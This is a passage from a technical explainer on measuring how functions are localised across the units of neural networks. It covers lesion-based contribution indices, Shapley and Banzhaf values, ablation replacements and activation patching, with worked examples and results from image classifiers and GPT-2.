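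A similar reversal occurs in a recent language model that runs some of its layers twice. *Accordion* (2026) reports that removing the second pass of just one of layers 7, 8 and 9 raised the model's prediction error by an average of 8.22 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of information), or 24.65 summed over the three layers. Removing all three second passes together raised it by only 8.07. At least one of the single removals must therefore have raised the error more than the joint removal did. Once that second pass was gone, removing the other two improved the model, even though each of them was useful in the intact model. In the other three groups of adjacent layers that *Accordion* tested, the joint removal also raised the error by less than the average single removal. For groups of layers spaced further apart, the separate increases added up almost exactly to the joint increase.

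The method can fail even in a network where no unit ever does harm. Suppose a function has two alternative routes, one needing both A and B and the other needing both C and D. The pairs AB and CD, which work, must then have larger sums than AC and BD, which do not. But AB and CD together contain the same four units as AC and BD, so the two totals are equal, and the working pairs cannot both have larger sums than the failing pairs.

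One remedy is to assign contributions to combinations of units as well as to single units. In this example, adding one entry that equals 1 only when A and B are both intact, and another for C and D, would solve the problem. Ruppin reports that more complex evolved controllers did require such conjunctions, and takes this as strong evidence that assigning tasks to distinct individual regions is "a gross oversimplification". However, a contribution assigned to the pair AB does not show how much of it belongs to A, and N units have 2ᴺ − 1 possible combinations, so researchers must choose which ones to include.

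### An index of localisation

With a column of contributions in hand, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues could express localisation as one number. They took Lashley's equipotentiality as the zero point. If every unit contributes equally, the contributions have no spread, so the localisation of function k is the standard deviation of its column divided by the largest value that the standard deviation can take:

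Lₖ = std(column k) / √((N − 1)/N²)

The index is 0 if all the units contribute equally and 1 if a single unit contributes everything. Averaging the index over all functions gives a value for the whole network. The three evolved controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, in the order described above, so the one with the position sensor was the most localised.

If k of the N units share a function equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index equals √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))). The first two controllers had ten neurons each, so their scores correspond to about 2.6 and 4.8 neurons sharing the function equally. The third had roughly twice as many neurons, and its score corresponds to about 3.9.

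The index depends on which units the experimenter counts. Two units that contribute ½ each have an index of 0, meaning complete distribution. If two idle units are added to the list, the contributions become (½, ½, 0, 0). Their standard deviation is ¼, the maximum for four units is √3/4, and the index rises to 1/√3, or 0.58, although the network has not changed. As the number of idle units grows, the index approaches 0.71. This case is hard to avoid, because units that are idle for one function often contribute to another. In the network with paired units, C and D are idle for function X because they carry out function Y. X therefore counts as fully distributed if the list leaves them out and moderately localised if it includes them.

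The matching index for a unit's specialisation uses the rows of the matrix. In a preprint of the 2000 paper, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues define it for P functions as

Sᵢ = std(absolute values in row i) / √((P − 1)/P²)

The index is meant to give a score of 1 to a neuron that contributes to only one task. But a neuron scores 1 only if it also accounts for all of that task, because the columns of the matrix add up to 1 and the rows need not. In the network with the shared unit, A accounts for all of X and a quarter of Y, so it scores 0.75. B contributes only to Y, but it scores 0.25 because its share of Y is a quarter. The index therefore ranks the unit that contributes to two functions as more specialised than the unit that contributes to one. Dividing each row by its own total before taking the standard deviation corrects this, giving 0.6 for A and 1 for B.

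### Many answers that predict equally well

A deeper difficulty is that the best prediction does not determine the contributions. If A and B in the three-unit network have the same contribution a, that leaves 1 − 2a for C.

| Units removed | Sum of intact contributions | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 − a | 1 |
| A and B | 1 − 2a | 0 |
| C | 2a | 0 |
| A and C, or B and C | a | 0 |
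| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is perfect whenever f can separate the first two rows from the rest. This requires 1 − a to be larger than both 1 − 2a and 2a, which is true for every a strictly between 0 and 1/3. The localisation index is 1 − 3a. With a = 0.01, the index is 0.97 and the function looks almost entirely localised in C. With a = 0.33, the index is 0.01 and the function looks almost perfectly distributed. Both sets of contributions predict all eight results correctly, so more lesion experiments on the same three units could not distinguish between them.

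A and B can receive unequal contributions even though they play identical roles. For example, contributions of 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C also fit the data perfectly. The only requirements for a perfect fit are that A's and B's contributions are positive and that C's is larger than either.

Two quite different networks can also have the same contributions. If a = 0.2, the contributions are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. These also fit a network that uses only C, with A and B idle. In that network, f must rise between 0.4, the sum without C, and 0.6, the sum for C alone. In the network with the spare part, f must rise between 0.6 and 0.8. A and B receive the same contributions whether they are idle or useful, and only f differs, so a published table of contributions is incomplete without the curve.

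This freedom also exists in networks that can partly succeed. Suppose two units add 0.3 and 0.7 to performance. Contributions of 0.1 and 0.9 still predict everything if f equals 0.3 at 0.1 and 0.7 at 0.9. Only the order of the sums matters, because a non-decreasing f can take any rising set of values at those sums. In any finite network, the best contributions can shift slightly without reversing that order.

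In larger networks, the contributions can usually shift much less. Ten units produce 1,024 sums, and where performance takes many different values, the contributions can change only slightly before two sums swap order. The smoothing of f also favours some solutions over others. These two effects may explain why the 2003 paper found stable contributions in its evolved controllers. If so, the stability depends partly on the network's size and the smoothing method, neither of which is part of the definition.

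### Straight-line fits in large networks

Fixing f as a straight line removes this freedom. Predicted performance is then a constant plus the contributions of the intact units, and ordinary linear regression finds a single best-fitting set of values if the lesions are varied enough. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists linear approximation as one of three families of methods for attributing a model's behaviour to its parts.

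For the three-unit network, regression on all eight lesions gives A and B 0.25 each and C 0.75. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with a localisation index of 0.4. The solution is unique, but its predictions are worse. The line predicts a performance of 0.5 for C alone, when the actual performance is 0, and −0.25 for a network with no units left.

The answer also depends on how heavily the experimenter damages the network. If each unit is independently missing with probability q, the fitted contributions of A and B are each q(1 − q) and that of C is 1 − q². Removing half the units on average gives the index of 0.4 above. Removing 5 per cent on average raises it to 0.87, because A and B are then rarely missing together and the regression reflects little more than the effects of single lesions.

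Linear models have nevertheless proved useful in networks far too large for the original algorithm's tests. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) divided image classifiers into as many as 82,944 components and measured the effects of up to 200,000 random lesions. For each image, they used a linear model to predict the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. In a network of 22,720 components trained on ImageNet, with 5 per cent removed at a time, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured results, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single lesions.

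The gap between 0.34 and 0.65 is good evidence for learning from combined lesions, even with a crude model of how their effects combine. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions in such networks are highly non-linear and that a linear model is misspecified. Their predictions became less accurate as the damage moved away from the level used for fitting. For a smaller classifier, the linear model was fitted with 10 per cent of components missing, and the correlation fell from 0.74 at that level to 0.68 with 15 per cent missing.

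*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of lesions by assuming that only a few attention heads matter for any task. It uses lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the contributions and so drives most of them to exactly zero. This can match one-at-a-time searches with up to fifty times fewer evaluations. But a method that sets most contributions to zero will report localised functions almost by construction, so a high localisation index from a lasso fit is weak evidence. Bair and colleagues also run a stronger test, in which they remove the selected heads together and check whether the model fails at the task but can still do others.

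Their method treats interactions between heads as noise, which is risky where heads back each other up. If each head in GPT-2 small had a 5 per cent chance of removal, all three name movers would be missing in only about one lesion in 8,000, so a regression would have little data from which to estimate what the backups can do. *ProxySPEX* (2025) instead fits interactions between attention heads, both within a layer and across layers. It compares this fit with a lasso fit by using each to choose which heads of a Llama model to keep. As with Ruppin's conjunctions, the drawback of including interactions is that part of the performance is then assigned to groups of heads rather than to individual heads.

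Another response is to stop using prediction as the standard for assigning shares. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005), which shares two authors with the original definition, argues that the Shapley value is more suitable for this purpose than error minimisation. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that gives each unit a unique contribution once the performance under every lesion is known.

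## Contribution as a fair share of performance: the Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members, based on what every possible subgroup could earn on its own. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) applied this rule to networks in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The units are the members, and a set S earns v(S), the network's performance with only S intact. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, uses the same kind of lesion data as the algorithm of Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, but it defines a unit's contribution as its share of the intact network's performance and no longer requires contributions to predict anything. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the method was first applied to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey and to experiments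 that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

### Restoring units in every order

Suppose an experimenter starts with every unit lesioned and restores the units one at a time. Each restoration changes performance by some amount, which may be zero or negative. The Shapley value of unit i is the average change that follows its restoration, taken over all N! possible orders:

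φᵢ = (1/N!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) with i) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here R is an order of the units, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that come before i in R. The same set S comes before i in many orders, so the formula is also a weighted average over sets, in which a set of size s has weight s!(N − s − 1)!/N!.

The three-unit network, which needs C and at least one of A and B, has only six orders:

| Order of restoration | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
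|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

C gets the credit unless it is added first, when neither A nor B is present. The localisation index of these shares is 0.5. For the same network, single lesions gave an index of 1, and the predictive definition allowed any value strictly between 0 and 1. The Shapley value also distinguishes this network from the one in which C does everything and A and B are idle, where the shares are 0, 0 and 1.

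### Why only one division satisfies the axioms

The case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the performance of the intact network.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every set of other units receive equal shares.
- Null player: a unit that never makes any difference receives nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each unit's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

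Efficiency assumes that a network with no units left scores zero. If it scores above zero, as it can on any task where some answers are right by chance, the shares add up to the full network's gain over that score.

The first three axioms allow more than one way to divide performance among the units. One gives an equal share to every unit that ever makes a difference. In the three-unit network, this rule gives each unit a third and produces a localisation index of 0, although C is indispensable and A is not. Additivity excludes this rule and is the main reason that only one rule satisfies all the axioms.

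It does so by breaking a complicated network into simple ones. Any table of performances can be written in exactly one way as a sum of terms, each of which pays a fixed amount, called a dividend, when all the units in some set are intact. For the three-unit network, writing A, B and C as 1 for intact and 0 for lesioned,

v = AC + BC − ABC

The last term corrects for double counting when all three units are present. For any one term, the units outside it are null players and get nothing. The units inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which by efficiency add up to the term's dividend. The first three axioms therefore determine each unit's share of each term, and by additivity a unit's share for the whole network is the sum of these. A gets ½ from AC and −1/3 from ABC, which makes 1/6. C gets ½ + ½ − 1/3 = 2/3.

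Additivity cannot do this alone. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that for any two of symmetry, null player and additivity, another way of dividing the total satisfies both but violates the third. For instance, using only the order A, B, C satisfies every condition except symmetry and gives C all the credit.

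Kaufman and colleagues used dividends to describe five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light by repairing DNA. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of deleted genes and used a statistical predictor for the others. Keeping only the largest dividends left this approximation:

survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1)

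Each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is present and 0 if it is missing. The formula omits the fifth gene, CTF18, because its effect was too small. RAD18 appears in every term, so deleting it reduces predicted survival to zero. If we divide each term equally among its genes, RAD18's share is 0.425, and the next largest is REV3's at 0.247. Performance can therefore depend completely on a unit whose Shapley value is less than half, because the credit is shared with the other units it needs to achieve anything.

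### Synergy and redundancy between two units

A share does not show which other units it depends on. A network in which A and B each add 1/6 to performance and C adds 2/3, whatever else is present, has the same Shapley values as the network with the spare part. Keinan and colleagues' method therefore includes a measure of the interaction between two units. Kaufman and colleagues define it as

I(i, j) = φ(i and j together) − φ(i, with j lesioned) − φ(j, with i lesioned)

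In the first term, i and j count as one compound unit that the experimenter restores in a single step. The other two terms are the value of each unit when the other unit is permanently missing from the network.

In the three-unit network, A and B treated as one unit are worth ½, because performance requires both that unit and C. A is also worth ½ when B is lesioned, as is B when A is lesioned, so the interaction between them is ½ − ½ − ½ = −½. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, since the pair is worth less than the sum of what each is worth in the other's absence. A and C together are worth 1, A without C is worth 0, and C without A is worth ½, so their interaction is +½, which indicates synergy. In the network whose units add their amounts, every interaction is zero.

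Ignoring combinations of more than two units can give the wrong shares. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) takes this shortcut when it ranks the attention heads of language models by each head's own dividend plus half of every dividend it shares with one other head. Applied to the three-unit network, that formula would give A and B ½ each and C 1, a total of twice the network's performance, because it omits the correction for all three units together. The paper also computes its scores from the entropy (the unpredictability) of the heads' attention patterns and not from lesions, so a low score does not by itself show that a head is dispensable.

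### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2ᴺ sets. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* notes that early versions of the method needed these performances or an approximation of them. Kaufman and colleagues trained a predictor on the lesions they had and calculated the shares from its output. Each share averages many predictions, so errors tend to cancel unless the predictor is biased in one direction.

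Another approach is to sample orders at random. Working through one order requires measuring about N lesioned networks and gives one gain for every unit. Averaging a unit's gains over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, with a typical error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. Nineteen neurons have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders, but sampling a thousand may be enough for a stable ranking.

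### Space Invaders

The number 19 comes from the network that Fakhar and Hilgetag trained to play Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. An evolutionary algorithm chose the network's wiring and weights. Twelve input neurons received two successive frames of the game, each compressed to six numbers; two frames were used because one does not show which way the shots are travelling. Six output neurons represented the six possible actions. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. It scored only 175 when it received noise in place of the game and 129 when its weights were shuffled, so it had learned something, though not much.

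Fakhar and Hilgetag first lesioned each of the 19 neurons and 51 connections individually. They lesioned a neuron by cutting all the connections into and out of it. They ran 512 trials for each lesion and scored each trial as the average of 16 games. They estimated the Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 orders of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations of lesions in all.

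In single-lesion tests, input neurons −1 and −9 appeared to be the most important. Removing neuron 0 had little effect, even though this cuts all eleven of its connections, including one that runs from the neuron back to itself. Yet cutting only that self-connection did serious harm, more than cutting any other single connection.

Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Input neuron −4 had a large negative value, and the Shapley values for the connections showed that this came from the connection from −4 to 0, although cutting that connection alone had made no notable difference.

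The activity of the neurons explains the pattern. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself through a self-connection, which normally keeps its activity low enough for other actions to be chosen. Without this self-connection, the input from −4 drives neuron 0 too high. Neuron 0 competes mainly with neuron 4, the output for a frequently chosen action, which depends on input from neuron −1. Neurons −1 and −4 tend to be active at opposite times, so neuron 4's activity falls as neuron 0's rises, and the network stands still and gets shot. Cutting the input from −4 as well restores performance. Removing neuron 0 entirely does no harm because it cuts both connections.

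This is Sprague's effect in a network whose weights never change. To see how the shares arise, suppose performance is 0 when the excitatory input is present without the self-connection, and 1 otherwise. If both are removed and the self-connection is restored first, performance stays at 1 throughout. If the input is restored first, performance falls to 0, and restoring the self-connection brings it back to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection contributes +½ and the input −½. These shares add up to zero because performance is 1 both with and without the pair. The interaction between the two connections is +1, and this pair also had the strongest synergy in the real network.

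So the negative value means that the input from −4 does harm on average across the lesions, mostly when the self-connection is missing. It does not imply that the intact network would play better without the input. Evolution could have deleted the input, but instead it added a second connection that cancels it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's high rank to its self-connection, but this part of their explanation is less complete. Lesioning the neuron always removes the input along with the self-connection, and under their mechanism losing both should be harmless. The neuron's value as a whole must therefore come from networks in which other neurons are missing too. The study does establish that single lesions can be consistent with other evidence and still mislead. The single lesions that hurt performance most also changed the correlations between the neurons' activities most, which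 would have reassured anyone relying on single lesions. The Shapley values showed no such relationship.

### From 19 neurons to large models

Sampling 1,000 orders is impractical when each order contains thousands of units. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the calculation feasible for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in a picture. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by holding its output at its average value. They worked through each order backwards, removing filters from the intact network, and stopped measuring when accuracy fell below a threshold at which they considered the network no longer working. They also sought only the 100 most important filters, which let them concentrate the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Each shortcut reduced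 the computation roughly tenfold.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing twenty lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou then calculated Shapley values for single classes, such as zebras and dumbbells. For the four classes they present, removing the top filters by Shapley value harmed performance on the class more than removing the top filters by single-lesion score.

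Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to find filters worth deleting. In a smaller network that classified faces by gender, they measured accuracy on a test set balanced across four groups and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent.

Finding twenty critical filters out of 17,216 does not establish that image recognition is localised in them. They are necessary as a group, but nothing here suggests that they could recognise a picture without the other 17,196. Low values for most filters do not settle the question either, because thousands of small shares can add up to a large part of the total. Calculating the localisation index would require all the values, but Ghorbani and Zou designed their algorithm to find the top filters, not to estimate every value accurately. In the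 smaller network, however, its values came very close to those from full sampling.

All these contributions are shares of a single score. Later work applies the rule to the network's output itself, so a unit's contribution is as detailed as the output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, calculated each unit's contribution at every moment of a signal. They began with an artificial neuron that received 30 waves. When the neuron added the waves together, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. When it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it compressed the sum with a nonlinear function, the contributions were distorted in ways that could not be seen from any single wave. In a recurrent network that generated a chaotic signal, one neuron contributed considerably to the signal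 even though its activity barely fluctuated.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* extends this to every element of a large output, such as each pixel of a generated image. Each lesioned network produces a complete output, so the same set of lesions can be used for every element. The result for one unit, which the paper calls a Shapley mode, is a map with the same dimensions as the output. The paper applies the method to image generators and to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model whose layers contain alternative blocks called experts. In Mixtral, it finds experts that serve particular languages.

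A map of this kind differs from a share of performance, because a unit may contribute strongly to the brightness of a pixel without making the picture any better. Fakhar and colleagues compare the map to asking which member of an orchestra played what, and the share to asking how much each member improved the performance.

### Objections to the averages and the axioms

The most developed criticism comes from statistics, where the players are the input variables of a model. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object that most subsets of the variables make poor models, and question why a variable's behaviour in them should matter. The same objection applies to lesions. Each unit is equally likely to take any position in a random order, so in about half of all orders at least half of the network is still missing when the unit is restored. No classifier runs in that state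 in normal use. Kumar and colleagues add that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar combinations of inputs may have little to do with what it learned. A heavily lesioned network is just as far from the conditions it was trained under.

Some of this damage is harmless to the calculation, because restoring one unit to a dead network usually gains nothing. This is why Ghorbani and Zou could leave such networks out. But the calculation does need some of the damage. For example, A's share of 1/6 comes entirely from the order C, A, B, where A is restored while B is still missing. In GPT-2 small, a given backup head is restored while all three name movers are missing in a quarter of all orders, whereas light random lesions hardly ever remove all three.

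The reply only partly succeeds, because many other heads are also missing in those orders, and the backup can affect performance only if the other components the name task needs have already returned. In a fragile network, nearly all the credit goes to units that return late, in the short stretch where performance climbs from nothing to its full level. The position of that stretch depends on how well the network tolerates random damage, which it never encountered in training.

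A second dispute concerns the axioms, which Shapley devised for dividing payoffs. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why importance should add up when variables interact. They also ask what a value of 7.2 means, and whether a variable with ten times the value of another is ten times as important. They prefer to measure the loss from leaving one variable out, which at least has a plain meaning. Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, regard the axioms and the unique answer they produce as the method's main advantage over minimising prediction error. Fakhar and colleagues defend the efficiency axiom in particular, arguing that if the contributions do not add up to the outcome, the analysis has probably missed something that contributed.

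Part of the statistical criticism does not apply to lesions. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that a variable with no influence on the outcome can receive a large Shapley value if it is correlated with variables that do have influence, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the point. This happens because their v(S) measures how well the variables in S can predict the outcome, and a correlated variable improves the prediction when the others are absent. A lesion experiment leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so removing an idle unit has no effect whichever other units are lesioned, and its Shapley value is exactly zero. However, Verdinelli and Wasserman's own remedy amounts to a single lesion when applied to a network, and it again gives A and B values of zero.

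The objection to efficiency is harder to answer. If a function needs both units P and Q, each receives ½. No experiment could show that P produces half the performance, since neither unit produces any of it alone. The ½ follows from choosing to divide the whole performance between the units and to treat them alike. It is therefore a convention rather than a finding about P, though a reasonable one that lets anyone who uses it compare networks on the same terms.

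The convention also depends on the list of players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of an input variable changes the shares of all the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the three-unit network, counting A and B as one unit gives that unit and C ½ each, and the localisation index is 0. Counting them separately raises C's share to 2/3 and the index to 0.5. With m interchangeable spares instead of two, C's share would be m/(m + 1), so adding spares would make the function look more localised in C even though C itself had not changed.

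Fakhar and Hilgetag stress another limit, which is that a Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes but not what it computes. Neuron 0 and neuron −4 stood out because of their Shapley values, but only a separate study of their activity showed that one of them represented doing nothing. The method is useful for deciding where to look in a network too large to inspect unit by unit.

The contributions also depend on how the lesions are weighted. The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed for measuring voting power, averages a unit's gain over all sets of the other units, weighting each set equally. It satisfies symmetry, null player and additivity but not efficiency. In the three-unit network it gives ¼, ¼ and ¾, the same values as linear regression on all eight lesions.

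These rules all average the gain from restoring a unit, but they assume different amounts of damage to the other units. Suppose each of the other units is missing independently with probability q. A matters only if B is missing and C is present, so the average gain from restoring A is q(1 − q). The average gain from restoring C is 1 − q². Both are the same as in the regression. Single lesions correspond to q = 0 and the Banzhaf value to q = ½. The Shapley value averages the gain over all values of q from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each.

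| Rule | Level of damage | A | B | C | Localisation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lesions | q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | q = ½ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.4 (after rescaling) |
| Shapley value | all levels equally | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values matters more in large networks. Almost every set of Inception-v3's filters contains close to half of them, so if the classifier fails with half its filters missing, every Banzhaf value will be close to zero. The Shapley value avoids this by giving every set size the same total weight, so lightly damaged networks count as much as heavily damaged ones. But an engineer who plans to delete 5 per cent of a network's units has good reason to prefer the contributions at q = 0.05 to either average.

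## What counts as removing a unit, and how the damage is scored

Every rule for combining lesions starts from v(S), the network's performance when only the units in S are intact. To remove a unit, the experimenter has to replace its activation with another number, because the next layer still needs an input. The value of v(S) depends on that number and on how the experimenter scores the network's output. Either choice can change which unit a function is attributed to, even before any averaging.

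### Five ways to replace an activation

The experiments described so far removed units in different ways. Morcos and colleagues held a removed unit at zero, Ghorbani and Zou held it at its average, and McGrath and colleagues gave it the value it had on unrelated prompts. Li and Janson (2024) compare these three methods with two others in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In all five, the input, the weights and the earlier units stay the same, and later units recompute their activations using the replacement value.

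- Zero ablation sets the unit to 0 on every input. This destroys everything in its activation, including any part that never changes.
- Mean ablation sets the unit to its average over a chosen set of inputs. The average level survives, and all variation around it disappears.
- Resampling gives the unit the value it takes on another input, drawn at random. This breaks the link with the current input but uses only values that the unit really takes.
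- Activation patching gives the unit the value it takes on a matched, "counterfactual" input, such as the same sentence with other names. Only what differs between the two inputs changes.
- Optimal ablation sets the unit to whichever constant harms performance least. Like zero and mean ablation, it destroys all information about the current input.

Suppose a unit h always has an activation of 5 and feeds a second unit that computes max(0, x + h − 5), where x comes from elsewhere. In the intact network, the second unit outputs max(0, x). Setting h to zero changes this to max(0, x − 5), which is 0 for every x up to 5. Setting h to its mean changes nothing, because the mean is 5. Both results are correct, because the second unit depends on receiving 5 from h, but h carries no information about the input.

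Mean ablation is not always the gentler choice. Suppose a unit u is +1 or −1 equally often, and the next layer computes its absolute value, which is always 1. The mean of u is 0, a value it never takes, so mean ablation changes the output to 0, while resampling leaves it at 1. Now add a unit w that is also +1 or −1 equally often but goes straight to the output. With x = 3, and a matched input that reverses the signs of u and w, the average squared changes in the output are:

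| Replacement | h | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation patching | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If one network contains all three units, each with its own output, and the score is the total squared change, zero ablation assigns nine elevenths of the function to h. Mean ablation splits it equally between u and w. Resampling, patching and optimal ablation all assign all of it to w.

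Resampling does twice as much damage to w as the optimal constant, because half the time it inserts the wrong sign. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". They want to measure deletion alone, so they ask how well the network could have done without the unit's information. A replacement drawn at random, without regard to the input, is a mixture of constants, so on average it does at least as much harm as the best constant.

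The difference is large in practice. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on the "Mary" and "John" name task. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 33 per cent as much damage as replacing it with the mean, 18 per cent as much as resampling it and 11 per cent as much as zeroing it. They attribute all the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing. That attribution depends partly on how spoofing is defined, because the same reasoning would count the entire effect of zeroing h as spoofing. Someone who wants to know whether the next unit depends on the 5 from h would count that effect as part of h's contribution.

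Zeroing can also insert a strong signal into a unit that separates two classes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The neutral value is 5, and 0 is far to the "false" side of it. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which the signal's strength is 1 in the intact model and −1 when reversed. On this scale, zeroing the neuron on a true statement gives a strength of −5. Replacing its activation with the mean gives 0 if both classes are equally common, and resampling gives either 1 or −1, depending on the draw. In real models the two activations are sometimes so close that even the mean is far from neutral, with strengths of up to 5.1 in either direction.

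### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on both and stores the activations. A third run uses one prompt but takes a single unit's activation from the other. Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the unit is necessary for the answer "Paris". Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore "Paris". This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than v({i}), because the rest of the network is still working, though on the corrupted prompt.

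Corrupting a head and restoring it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one recovers the correct answer. If the job needs both, corrupting one is enough to lose the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in GPT-2 small. Restoring one name mover head raised the correct name's lead over the other name by 2.575, while corrupting it lowered the lead by only 0.294. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse, contributing almost nothing when restored alone.

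This resembles the difference between restoring a unit first and restoring it last in the Shapley calculation, except that in patching the later units recompute their outputs. The gap between the two directions is an interaction between the unit and the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. In a grammar task whose prompts differed by one word, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads (rank correlation 0.996). In the name task, whose prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

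Some interactions are small. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a name mover's effect changes when an earlier head changes. Patching one head at a time cannot test this, so they also changed the earlier head and ran the model both with the name mover's output kept and with it replaced. The name mover's effect changed by a median of 2.6 per cent of its typical size. But they held the name mover's output fixed, so the result leaves out the earlier head's main influence, which is on that output.

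### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Exact patching takes one run of the model per unit. Attribution patching estimates the result instead. If m is the score, h is the unit's activation and h′ is its activation on the matched input, then

estimated change = (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h

The gradient ∂m/∂h is the rate at which the score changes as h changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives this rate for every unit at once.

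The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same from h to h′. Suppose the next unit again computes max(0, x + h − 5), but h now varies. If x = −2 and h = 5, the output is 0 and a slight change in h leaves it at 0, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. But patching in h′ = 10 raises the output to 3. Attention heads cause similar errors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a head that gives a word a tiny attention weight α will attend to it strongly only after the underlying attention score has risen by about log(1/α). For α = 0.001 that is a rise of about 7, and the gradient at the starting point is little guide to the effect of a rise that large.

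A remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the unit's two activations. In the example, the gradients at h = 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, and multiplying it by the difference of 5 gives the correct answer, 3. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version that takes the points along a straight line between the two inputs instead of between two activations of one unit.

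### What each score detects

The lead of the correct answer is its logit minus the logit of a competing answer. If these are the only two possible answers, the lead determines the probability of the correct one, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In each row below, removing a unit lowers the lead by 3:

| Lead | Answer | Probability of correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
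| 12 → 9 | still correct | 0.99999 → 0.9999 | 0.00001 → 0.0001 |
| 4 → 1 | still correct | 0.98 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.31 |
| 1 → −2 | now wrong | 0.73 → 0.12 | 0.31 → 2.13 |

When the lead falls from 4 to 1, it shrinks by three quarters, but accuracy does not change, because accuracy changes only when another answer overtakes the correct one. Loss reflects smaller changes, but mainly when the answer is already in some doubt. The lead falls by the same amount, 3, in every row.

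When there are more than two possible answers, the lead of one over another can miss some of the damage. A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not affect the lead of "Mary" over "John", but without it the model might not produce a name at all. Accuracy and loss would reflect this. Zhang and Nanda regard the lead's insensitivity to such a head as an advantage, because the head does not help to choose between the names.

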